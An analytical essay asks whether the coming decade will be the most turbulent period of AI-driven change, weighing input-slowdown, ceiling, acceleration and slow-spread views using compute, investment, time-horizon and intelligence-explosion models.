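# Will the next ten years be the most turbulent period of AI-driven change?

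## What "the most turbulent decade" could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do work that normally requires human thought, such as writing software, proving theorems or holding a conversation. Most of today's leading systems are large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and then train further to reason and carry out long tasks. These systems have improved quickly since about 2020, and researchers disagree about what comes next. Some expect the greatest upheaval in the years to about 2036, followed by calmer decades. Others expect the upheaval to grow from decade to decade, or to arrive so gradually that no decade stands out.

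The question is whether 2027 to 2036 will be more turbulent than any later decade. The answer could be no even if the coming ten years are extraordinarily disruptive, because the 2050s could turn out worse. A fairly mild decade could also be the most turbulent if every later one were milder still. Comparisons with past decades, such as the 1940s, are irrelevant. The start and end dates are also a little arbitrary. A burst of change from 2034 to 2040 would fit the idea that turbulence will come soon and then subside, even though more than half of it would fall after 2036.

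### Speed, turbulence and harm

Speed of change is how much AI capability, economic output or working life changes in a year. Turbulence, or volatility, is change that is large, uneven and hard to predict. Harm is the damage that change does to people. In everyday talk, people use "disruption" for all three, which causes a good deal of the disagreement about the next decade.

An economy can change quickly without being turbulent if the change is predictable. One that grew by a steady 30% a year would double about every 2.6 years and be nearly fourteen times as large after ten years, which is far beyond anything on record for a large country. But if everyone could rely on that rate, a government could budget for it and a firm could plan its factories around it. An economy that grew by 10%, shrank by 8% and then grew by 15% would change much less in total but be harder to live in. Steady growth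 in total output can also hide upheaval, such as the loss of whole occupations. The question of turbulence therefore needs separate answers for capability, output and working life.

They may well peak at different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when widely used products include it, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Its example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the study discusses, the median date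 was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, but some presumably reflects a belief that use lags far behind ability.

Faster change makes blunders more likely by leaving less time to decide. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine every discovery and political upheaval of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The compression matters because human thought and institutional timetables do not speed up with everything else. The effect is like keeping technology at its ordinary pace while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill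 and Moorhouse argue that faster progress would be harder to handle, not that it would be worse than the usual kind. That seems right, since a fast decade could still go well, and an engineered pathogen could kill millions in a year of ordinary growth.

### Four views, and a fifth possibility

On the input-slowdown view, change peaks around 2030 because computing power and research staff cannot keep growing at today's rate. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the turning point between 2028 and 2032, but allows that AI may by then do enough of the research to keep progress going.

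The ceiling view is that AI triggers a short burst of extreme progress, which ends when technology nears its limits. Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not. They expect the feedback loop of AI improving AI that drives this progress to level off eventually.

According to the continuing-acceleration view, later decades will be more disruptive than the coming one, because each acceleration makes the next one possible. AI could design capable robots that build factories and more robots, and the physical world would then change fastest well after software did.

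People who hold the slow-spread view expect AI's effects to arrive over several decades rather than in a single turbulent one, because firms and governments take that long to reorganise around a new tool. The standard precedent, which Sarma and colleagues cite, is electricity in American manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted it.

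Two of these positions could both be right, one about AI capability and the other about its adoption. Capability could quickly reach a ceiling inside a few companies while offices and hospitals change as slowly as electrification spread.

A catastrophe could also make the next ten years the most turbulent by leaving no later decade to compare them with. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) used published studies to draw five paths for world output per person up to 2050, including modest growth, an intelligence explosion (a rapid escalation of capability as AI improves itself) and human extinction. If extinction happened in 2033, 2027 to 2036 would be the most turbulent decade by default. Nobody who predicted turbulence followed by calm should count that as a success, because the calm would never have come.

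### What a smoother era might look like

Calm could take several forms, some far more pleasant than others. The most familiar is a plateau, in which technology stops improving much and people get used to what they have. Another is the 30% economy described above, in which change never slows but becomes regular enough to plan around.

Growth of that kind cannot go on for ever, although it could outlast everyone now alive. The time until a growing quantity hits a limit is *t = k/r*, where *r* is the growth rate and *k* is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by the present level. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) applies this formula to energy use. At 1% a year, civilisation would take about 3,000 years to reach the whole output of the Sun, which makes *k* about 30. At 15% a year, the rate the paper takes from the build-up of AI infrastructure, it would take 200 years,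 and would reach nearer limits within decades. Because *k* is a logarithm, a much higher limit adds relatively little time. For the energy of an entire galaxy, *k* is about 50, which gives about 330 years at 15% growth.

The third form is lock-in, in which institutions or values become fixed for a very long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a regime whose army and police are loyal machines, so it no longer depends on human supporters who might change their minds. Such a society might have very little turbulence and still be a terrible place to live.

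### Three shapes of growth

Much of the disagreement between the views is about the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year. A quantity that doubles yearly goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and O'Neill and colleagues point out that each doubling brings as much growth as the entire history before it. On an exponential curve, the latest decade is therefore always the fastest so far in absolute terms, even though every decade has the same percentage growth.

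With super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time in years is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which never exceeds 10, so an unlimited number of doublings fits inside ten years. Some economic models behave this way. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but together they feed each other until output becomes unbounded in finite time. No real economy can do that, so in practice the result means that growth would keep speeding up until something outside the model stopped it.

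Logistic growth, the S-curve, begins as an exponential, is fastest at its midpoint and flattens towards a ceiling. If a quantity starts at 1, doubles yearly at first and has a ceiling of 100, its value after *t* years is 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^−t).

| Year | Plain doubling | Logistic curve | Gain during the year | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 98% |
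| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 96% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 93% |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 6.4 | 86% |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 10.5 | 76% |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 14.8 | 61% |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 17.1 | 44% |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 15.7 | 28% |
| 9 | 512 | 83.8 | 11.7 | 16% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 7.4 | 9% |

For the first three years the two curves are nearly the same, and any noise in the measurements would make them indistinguishable. By year 10 they differ elevenfold. On the curve that levels off, the yearly gain peaks between years 6 and 7, as the curve passes 50, but percentage growth falls from the start. Someone who measures turbulence by percentage growth will therefore place the most turbulent period early, while someone who uses absolute change will place it in the middle.

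The example also shows that the fastest year need not be the least predictable. If an observer expects last year's percentage growth to repeat each year, the forecast is always too high, but the largest miss comes in year 8, when the forecast is 81 and the true figure is 72. By then, the fastest year has already passed. If AI follows an S-curve, the years just after its midpoint may be the most confusing, especially for investors and governments that planned on the earlier trend.

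People have already misread real data on this question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an AI is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons at 50% reliability. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, which suggested that a plateau might be near. The logistic curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential did, but the comparison was biased in its favour because the two fits minimised different kinds of error.

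Then the horizons kept climbing. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint. METR measured a horizon of nearly five hours for one model in December 2025, as Sarma and colleagues report, and by September 2026 the best models were past 16 hours, according to 80,000 Hours. That S-curve's ceiling was too low, but one with a higher ceiling could still fit. Ge and colleagues had written that the data alone could not rule out either shape. They also proposed a model in which capability is the product of several S-curves, one for each technique. The product can look like unbroken exponential growth as long as a new technique takes off while the last one flattens, but the growth stops when new techniques stop arriving.

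The choice of unit matters too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Steady doublings in task length can therefore hide uneven gains in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the time horizons rose exponentially, a trend still visible when METR's original chart ended in May 2026.

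### AI in December 2026

Frontier models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to a report on METR's November update (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). In October, AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, according to 80,000 Hours. Models' judgement lags behind, however. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Day-to-day work is also messier than benchmarks. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's (*The Most Important Charts in AI are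 Wrong*, 2026). Even so, AI is probably speeding up its own development. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on the company's benchmark index. It thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but lacked decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as the most informative.

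## The view that AI's inputs stop multiplying around 2030

As AI has improved, companies have rapidly increased both the computing power they use to train and run models and the number of people working on better ones. The input-slowdown view rests on the claim that neither can keep multiplying like this. Benjamin Todd makes a detailed case for it in the 80,000 Hours article, which he updated in October 2026.

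His argument starts from two growth rates. Developers have increased the computing power used for training more than fourfold each year. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives about a twelvefold annual increase in "effective" computing power.

Neither rate can last. More computing power takes chips, electricity and money. Better algorithms take researchers, and since each discovery tends to be harder than the one before, steady progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. Revenue from models has to pay for the next generation before it becomes unaffordable, and models have to start doing useful research before companies run out of people to hire. If neither happens by about 2028 to 2032, progress slows. Todd concludes that AGI is more likely to arrive while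 the inputs are growing fastest, and that the chance of it in any given year drops substantially afterwards.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He reasoned that much of the decade's growth in spending and chip performance could happen only once. The numbers behind the argument have improved since then.

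### Growth by taking a larger share

AI's computing power has grown faster than the chip industry because AI has taken a growing share of what the industry makes. That share cannot pass 100%, so this kind of growth has to end.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, but until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies (the part of a chip that does the calculating) in 2025. By October 2026, Todd put AI's share of the most advanced capacity at around half. The market-research firm TrendForce, as quoted by Live in the Future, puts AI's share of one generation of TSMC's production at 36% in 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. These estimates cover different sets of chips, but they all imply that AI has already taken much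 of the capacity it could take from phones, and a share of around half can double only once more.

The leading AI companies have also taken a larger share of the AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Suppose the two companies start with 20 units out of 100 and both growth rates continue:

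| Year | World total | The two companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% |
| 6 | 72,900 | 81,920 | 112% |

Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. In the sixth year the companies would need more chips than exist, so from then on they can grow only as fast as the whole industry.

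More recent figures bring that date closer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Because chips also get cheaper, the companies' computing power has probably grown faster than their spending. If their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.6-fold, a 20% share becomes 80% in a little over three years, or by early 2029 counting from the end of 2025.

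Training runs have grown in the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute (the computing power used to train a model) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2025 a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it lasted, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. If that share doubles every year, as these growth rates imply, one run would need every AI chip in the world by about 2031.

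Growth in chip sales has already slowed once, from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that it has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, which had brought in no revenue by July 2026.

### Machines, power and waiting time

Once AI uses most of the advanced chipmaking capacity, making more chips will require more factories. The factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. *Dylan Patel* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with the head of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, puts ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030, and the number needed for each gigawatt of AI chips at 3.5. Because factories keep the machines for years, chip output can rise even if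 ASML's production doesn't, but it cannot triple every year.

Todd thinks that even if ASML produced as much as it could, world chip output might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year. Computing power that triples every year grows ninefold in two years. At 1.56, the same increase takes log 9 / log 1.56, or about 4.9 years. Allowing for some uncertainty, Todd expects two years' worth of progress to take three to five years.

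An earlier shortage, of advanced packaging, eased faster than this. Epoch AI found that this step, which joins logic dies to fast memory, was the scarce one in late 2024 and early 2025. AI was already using over 90% of the world's packaging capacity in 2025, so it could take little more from other uses. But TSMC raised packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Lithography will probably be harder to expand because a single company assembles the machines, which Todd calls the most complicated ever produced.

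Electricity looks like a softer limit. At current chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would take 40%. The country would need many new power plants, and permits or a shortage of skilled workers could delay them. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. The summary of the SemiAnalysis interview also describes power as a solvable problem, since more than 16 kinds of supplier can provide generating equipment.

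Large projects also take longer to finish. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a company waits for new computing power at different levels of investment:

| What the company has to do | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
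| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, which slows growth because investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI's stock of computing power was then worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to around 2035.

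So far companies have built faster than this estimate implied. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their spending by more than 2.2-fold a year, and the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the computing power of today's largest site by January 2028. This is evidence against long waits for data centres, but it is little evidence about new chip factories, which take the longest to build. The industry will need large numbers of new factories only when AI has used up the chip-making capacity it can take from phones.

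### What money can and cannot buy

Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft alone had forecast about $600 billion, according to Patel's firm. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors.

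Fourfold annual growth will cost far more once the leading AI companies have taken most of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that total investment would then have to more than double each year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. If investment were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or 7% to 8% of what the world now produces. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

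Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates how much the growth of AI computing power would slow if spending levelled off in 2028. The computing speed of the largest training systems was set to grow about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of this growth came from higher spending, because the computing power a dollar buys grows only about 1.4-fold a year. On the same trend, one training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and Nesov doubts that anyone would pay the 2030 price for AI that had not yet transformed the economy. If spending levelled off in 2028, growth would drop to 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold expansion of 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years, until about 2050.

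After a discussion with readers, Nesov allowed for slowly rising investment and revised the estimate to about 1.55-fold growth a year, which would complete the second 2,000-fold expansion in 2045. Todd's 1.56 comes from the supply of machines and Nesov's 1.55 mostly from budgets, so the close match is partly coincidence. Still, growth of around 50% a year seems a reasonable guess for a world in which AI remains useful but not transformative, though it could be lower. One reader pointed out that chips improve because companies keep spending more on designing them, so if that spending stops rising, the 1.4 may fall too.

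Nesov's forecast depended on stated conditions, one of which now looks doubtful. In 2025 it was unclear whether training models on problems with checkable answers gave them new abilities or only drew out what they had already learned from text. Text was also running short. Nesov calculated that the largest model of 2028 or 2029 might need 1,400 trillion tokens (word fragments), far more than exist. Since then, training on checkable problems has worked well enough that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark in September 2026, just over a year after that tier was released. A model can also generate its own training data for such problems, because a program can discard the wrong answers.

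Revenue has also grown fast. Frontier AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year by October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Their revenue tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and grew at a 5.5-fold annual rate in the first nine months of 2026. If the last rate held for about two and a half years, revenue would approach $10 trillion a year, enough to pay for almost any expansion. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years, so its customers could afford to fund several times that amount.

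But revenue could stop growing well before then. Todd's own case against rapid progress is that AI may become superhuman at tasks with clear answers but stay poor at long, messy ones. If coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the engineer's output roughly doubles. Once AI took over the tasks with clear answers, sales would level off, cheap open models would catch up and profits would shrink.

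If trillions of dollars arrived in 2028 and a new factory took four to five years to build, the extra chips would not appear until 2032 or 2033. Growth could therefore dip around 2030 and then pick up again, in which case the peak that the input-slowdown view predicts would be the first of two.

### Researchers and better algorithms

OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025. If it kept growing tenfold every four years, it would have 30,000 in 2029 and 300,000 in 2033. Not all of these people advance the technology, but the broader field has also grown quickly, with the yearly number of machine-learning papers doubling about every two years. Todd expects the supply of researchers to last until the end of the decade and growth to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace them by then.

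The effect of a chip shortage depends largely on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose training compute grows 1.56-fold a year instead of fourfold. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective computing power grows 4.7-fold a year instead of twelvefold, and progress that would have taken two years takes a little over three. If algorithmic gains also fall, for example to 1.5-fold a year, it takes nearly six years. Todd estimates five to seven years if both slow down.

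There is good evidence that algorithms can speed up progress without faster growth in chips. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since companies introduced reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason. Chip sales grew more slowly in this period than in 2023.

A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 also supports this view. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations in training. By Nesov's estimate, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 in 2022, so these models used at most five times as much. Fivefold growth every year would have produced a 625-fold increase by 2026. In *backslashN's Shortform*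 (2026), the forum user backslashN took Kaplan's figure as bad news for treaties that would control AI by monitoring computing power. Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, but also cut an estimate for a leading 2027 model from 6 × 10^27 operations to about 1.5 × 10^27 (the two figures assume different number formats).

If training runs are smaller than outsiders thought, companies have more room to enlarge them, and progress depends less on enlarging them. Both points weaken the case for a sharp slowdown around 2030.

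However, they don't show that algorithms can keep improving without more chips. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about ninety times as much. Much of that computing serves customers, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a modest final training run can follow many experiments. Todd therefore expects slower growth in computing power to slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI also thinks that new algorithms probably depend on growing computing power, though it regards this as a key uncertainty.

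The clearest test would be a leading company that kept improving its algorithms while its computing power stayed flat, but none has done so. A reader of Nesov's forecast guessed, with low confidence, that if computing power and hiring stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow by half over two or three years. If that guess is right, better algorithms would soften and delay a slowdown but not prevent it.

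### Slower growth with more chips every year

A slowdown in growth would still leave the world with far more computing power each year. Suppose the yearly output of AI chips has been tripling, has reached 100 units of computing power, and from then on grows at Todd's 56% a year. If nobody retires any chips, the total changes as follows:

| Year | New computing power | Total | Growth in the total |
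|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 200% |
| 1 | 156 | 306 | 104% |
| 2 | 243 | 549 | 80% |
| 3 | 380 | 929 | 69% |
| 4 | 592 | 1,521 | 64% |
| 5 | 924 | 2,445 | 61% |

Percentage growth falls by almost half in the first year. Yet in year 5 alone, factories add six times as much computing power as the whole world had in year 0. Epoch AI likewise says there is no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would grow for years, and each new generation would be better.

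The percentage matters most for capability, because each tenfold increase in training compute has so far brought a fairly steady gain in performance. The total matters more for how much work AI does, because it limits how many copies of a model can run at once. After 2030, new abilities could therefore arrive more slowly while the amount of work AI does keeps multiplying. That amount may grow faster than the table implies. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

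The reader who made the guess about algorithms expected that if growth in computing power dropped sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to learn how to use the chips they already have. The slowdown could itself be turbulent. Nesov expects that it would bring "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s, with many AI companies bankrupt or irrelevant, and that investment would later grow faster from a lower base.

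Todd gives the highest probability, about 40%, to a fast scenario in which transformative AI arrives within the next few years. He gives 30% to a medium scenario, in which progress begins to slow around 2029 but AI that can replace human programmers still arrives in the early 2030s. The remaining 30% covers all other outcomes, including a long scenario in which AI automates a lot of well-defined work but the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades. He warns that these odds can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

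Only the long scenario clearly fits the idea of a turbulent decade followed by a settled one. In the medium scenario, AI that surpasses human experts could arrive within a year of the automated programmers, or three to ten years after them. At the slow end of that range, the greatest upheaval would come in the early 2040s, after a lull that many people might have mistaken for the end of the turbulence.

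## The view that a short burst of progress ends at a ceiling

The input-slowdown view assumes that people will keep doing most AI research. If AI takes over that work, progress could speed up even as growth in chips and staff slows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. On the ceiling view, such an explosion would soon reach a limit.

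### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by defining AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, that it would take to match the research done by all the world's AI systems. They estimated its growth in early 2025 from two trends. The cost of running a model of a given quality was falling about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models was also growing 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers of the same quality each year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

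While AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth barely affects the total. That changes at parity, the point at which AI contributes as much as all human researchers put together. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two cases for the ten years after parity:

| | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | no growth | 2-fold a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
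| Computing power for running models | 2-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| AI research effort | 5-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
| Increase over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

(One passage in the paper gives ten billion-fold for the conservative case, but the growth rates multiply to ten million.)

Ten million times as much research would produce much less than ten million times as much progress, for two reasons. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Economists call these effects "stepping on toes" and "fishing out". By their estimates of both effects for 1930 to 2015, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold for technology to advance ten times as fast. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to hold that pace as ideas get harder to find, which is another 29-fold increase over the decade.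 Together, these increases mean that a century of progress in ten years takes about 620 times as much research. The conservative case supplies enough research for over 300 years of progress at today's rate.

The argument can hold even if computing power stops growing. The conservative case assumes that training runs have stopped growing but that companies still double the number of chips running AI each year. If the number of chips stopped growing too, algorithms that improved 2.5-fold a year would still multiply research effort about 9,500-fold in a decade, and even 1.9-fold a year would be just enough for the argument. But the argument does require algorithms to keep improving without more chips, and no leading company has yet shown that they can.

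Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to do physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that physical inputs account for about 30% of research. If these didn't grow at all, the required increase would rise from 600-fold to about 7,400-fold, and they allow for 10,000-fold to be safe. They add that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computational biology could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. AI could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing a single experiment and analysing the results.

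I think the weakest point is in a footnote, which credits the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers would presumably start with the work that can run in parallel. The remaining work would mostly be experiments that have to run one after another, as with drug trials.

If progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, ten million times the effort makes technology advance about 13 times as fast as today by the end of the decade. The average over the ten years is about seven times today's rate, which is still very fast but gives 70 years of progress rather than 300. The figure falls further once ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their conclusion is no longer clear under this assumption.

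### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Unlike the conservative case, the aggressive case involves a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Such loops often die out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier that saved researchers trips to the library. Xerox's own staff benefited too and could design the next photocopier slightly sooner, but the effect died out almost at once.

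The usual way to model such a loop is the equation

*dA/dt = kA^r*

Here *A* is the AI's ability, *dA/dt* is the rate at which it grows, *k* is a constant that sets the overall speed, and *r* measures how strongly present ability feeds into further progress. Each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows:

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Shape |
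|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long as the last | 1,023 years | straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | quadratic |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years | exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | half as long | 2 years | infinite after 2 years |

Below 1, ability keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. Above 1, that rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

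The value of *r* depends on how research works. In the standard model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, technology grows according to

*dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)*

- *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is how productive each one is.
- *λ*, which is at most 1, captures stepping on toes. If it is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.7 times as fast.
- *β*, which is above 0, captures fishing out. The larger it is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

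Now suppose that AI does all the research. The number of researchers is then *L = CA*, where *C* is the computing power available and *A* is the number of AI researchers that each unit of it can run. Substituting this for *L* gives

*dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)*

If computing power stays fixed, *δC^λ* is the constant *k*, and *r = 1 + λ − β*. So *r* is above 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*, which means the loop accelerates if better AI adds to the research faster than the remaining ideas get harder.

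The estimates MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the economy as a whole, *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4, make *r* equal to −0.65, which is too low for an explosion. Anyone who expects an explosion in AI software therefore has to show that it is much easier to improve than technology in general.

The main evidence comes from the years when people did the research. In the standard model, steady progress requires *λ* times the growth rate of research effort to equal *β* times the growth rate of technology. If software has improved faster than research effort has grown, *λ* must be larger than *β*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds this likely.

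In a rough calculation, the answer depends on what counts as research effort. OpenAI's staff grew 1.8-fold a year while algorithms improved threefold, so if effort means staff, *λ* is almost twice *β* and the loop explodes. If it means computing power, which grew fourfold, *λ* is only 0.8 times *β* and the loop fades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also says that limits on computing power for experiments and on training data could slow the loop. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the related problem that a larger research workforce may not be able to do all its work at once.

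These models also treat many weak researchers as a substitute for one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a given stock of chips produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do delay the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips across more tasks. An explosion with fixed chips and staff needs both to improve quickly.

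For both capability and efficiency, the threshold is a return of 1, at which doubling cumulative research doubles the quantity once. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurs in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so the real odds may be lower if the number of chips is fixed.

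Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* also gives about 50% for software alone. Tadepalli adapts Forethought's method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. Forethought gives higher odds to two slower loops, about 65% for AI that designs better chips and 80% for AI that helps produce more of them.

Feedback loops that would each fade on their own can sustain one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, while higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and financial loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5%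 automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as AI takes over more tasks fast enough.

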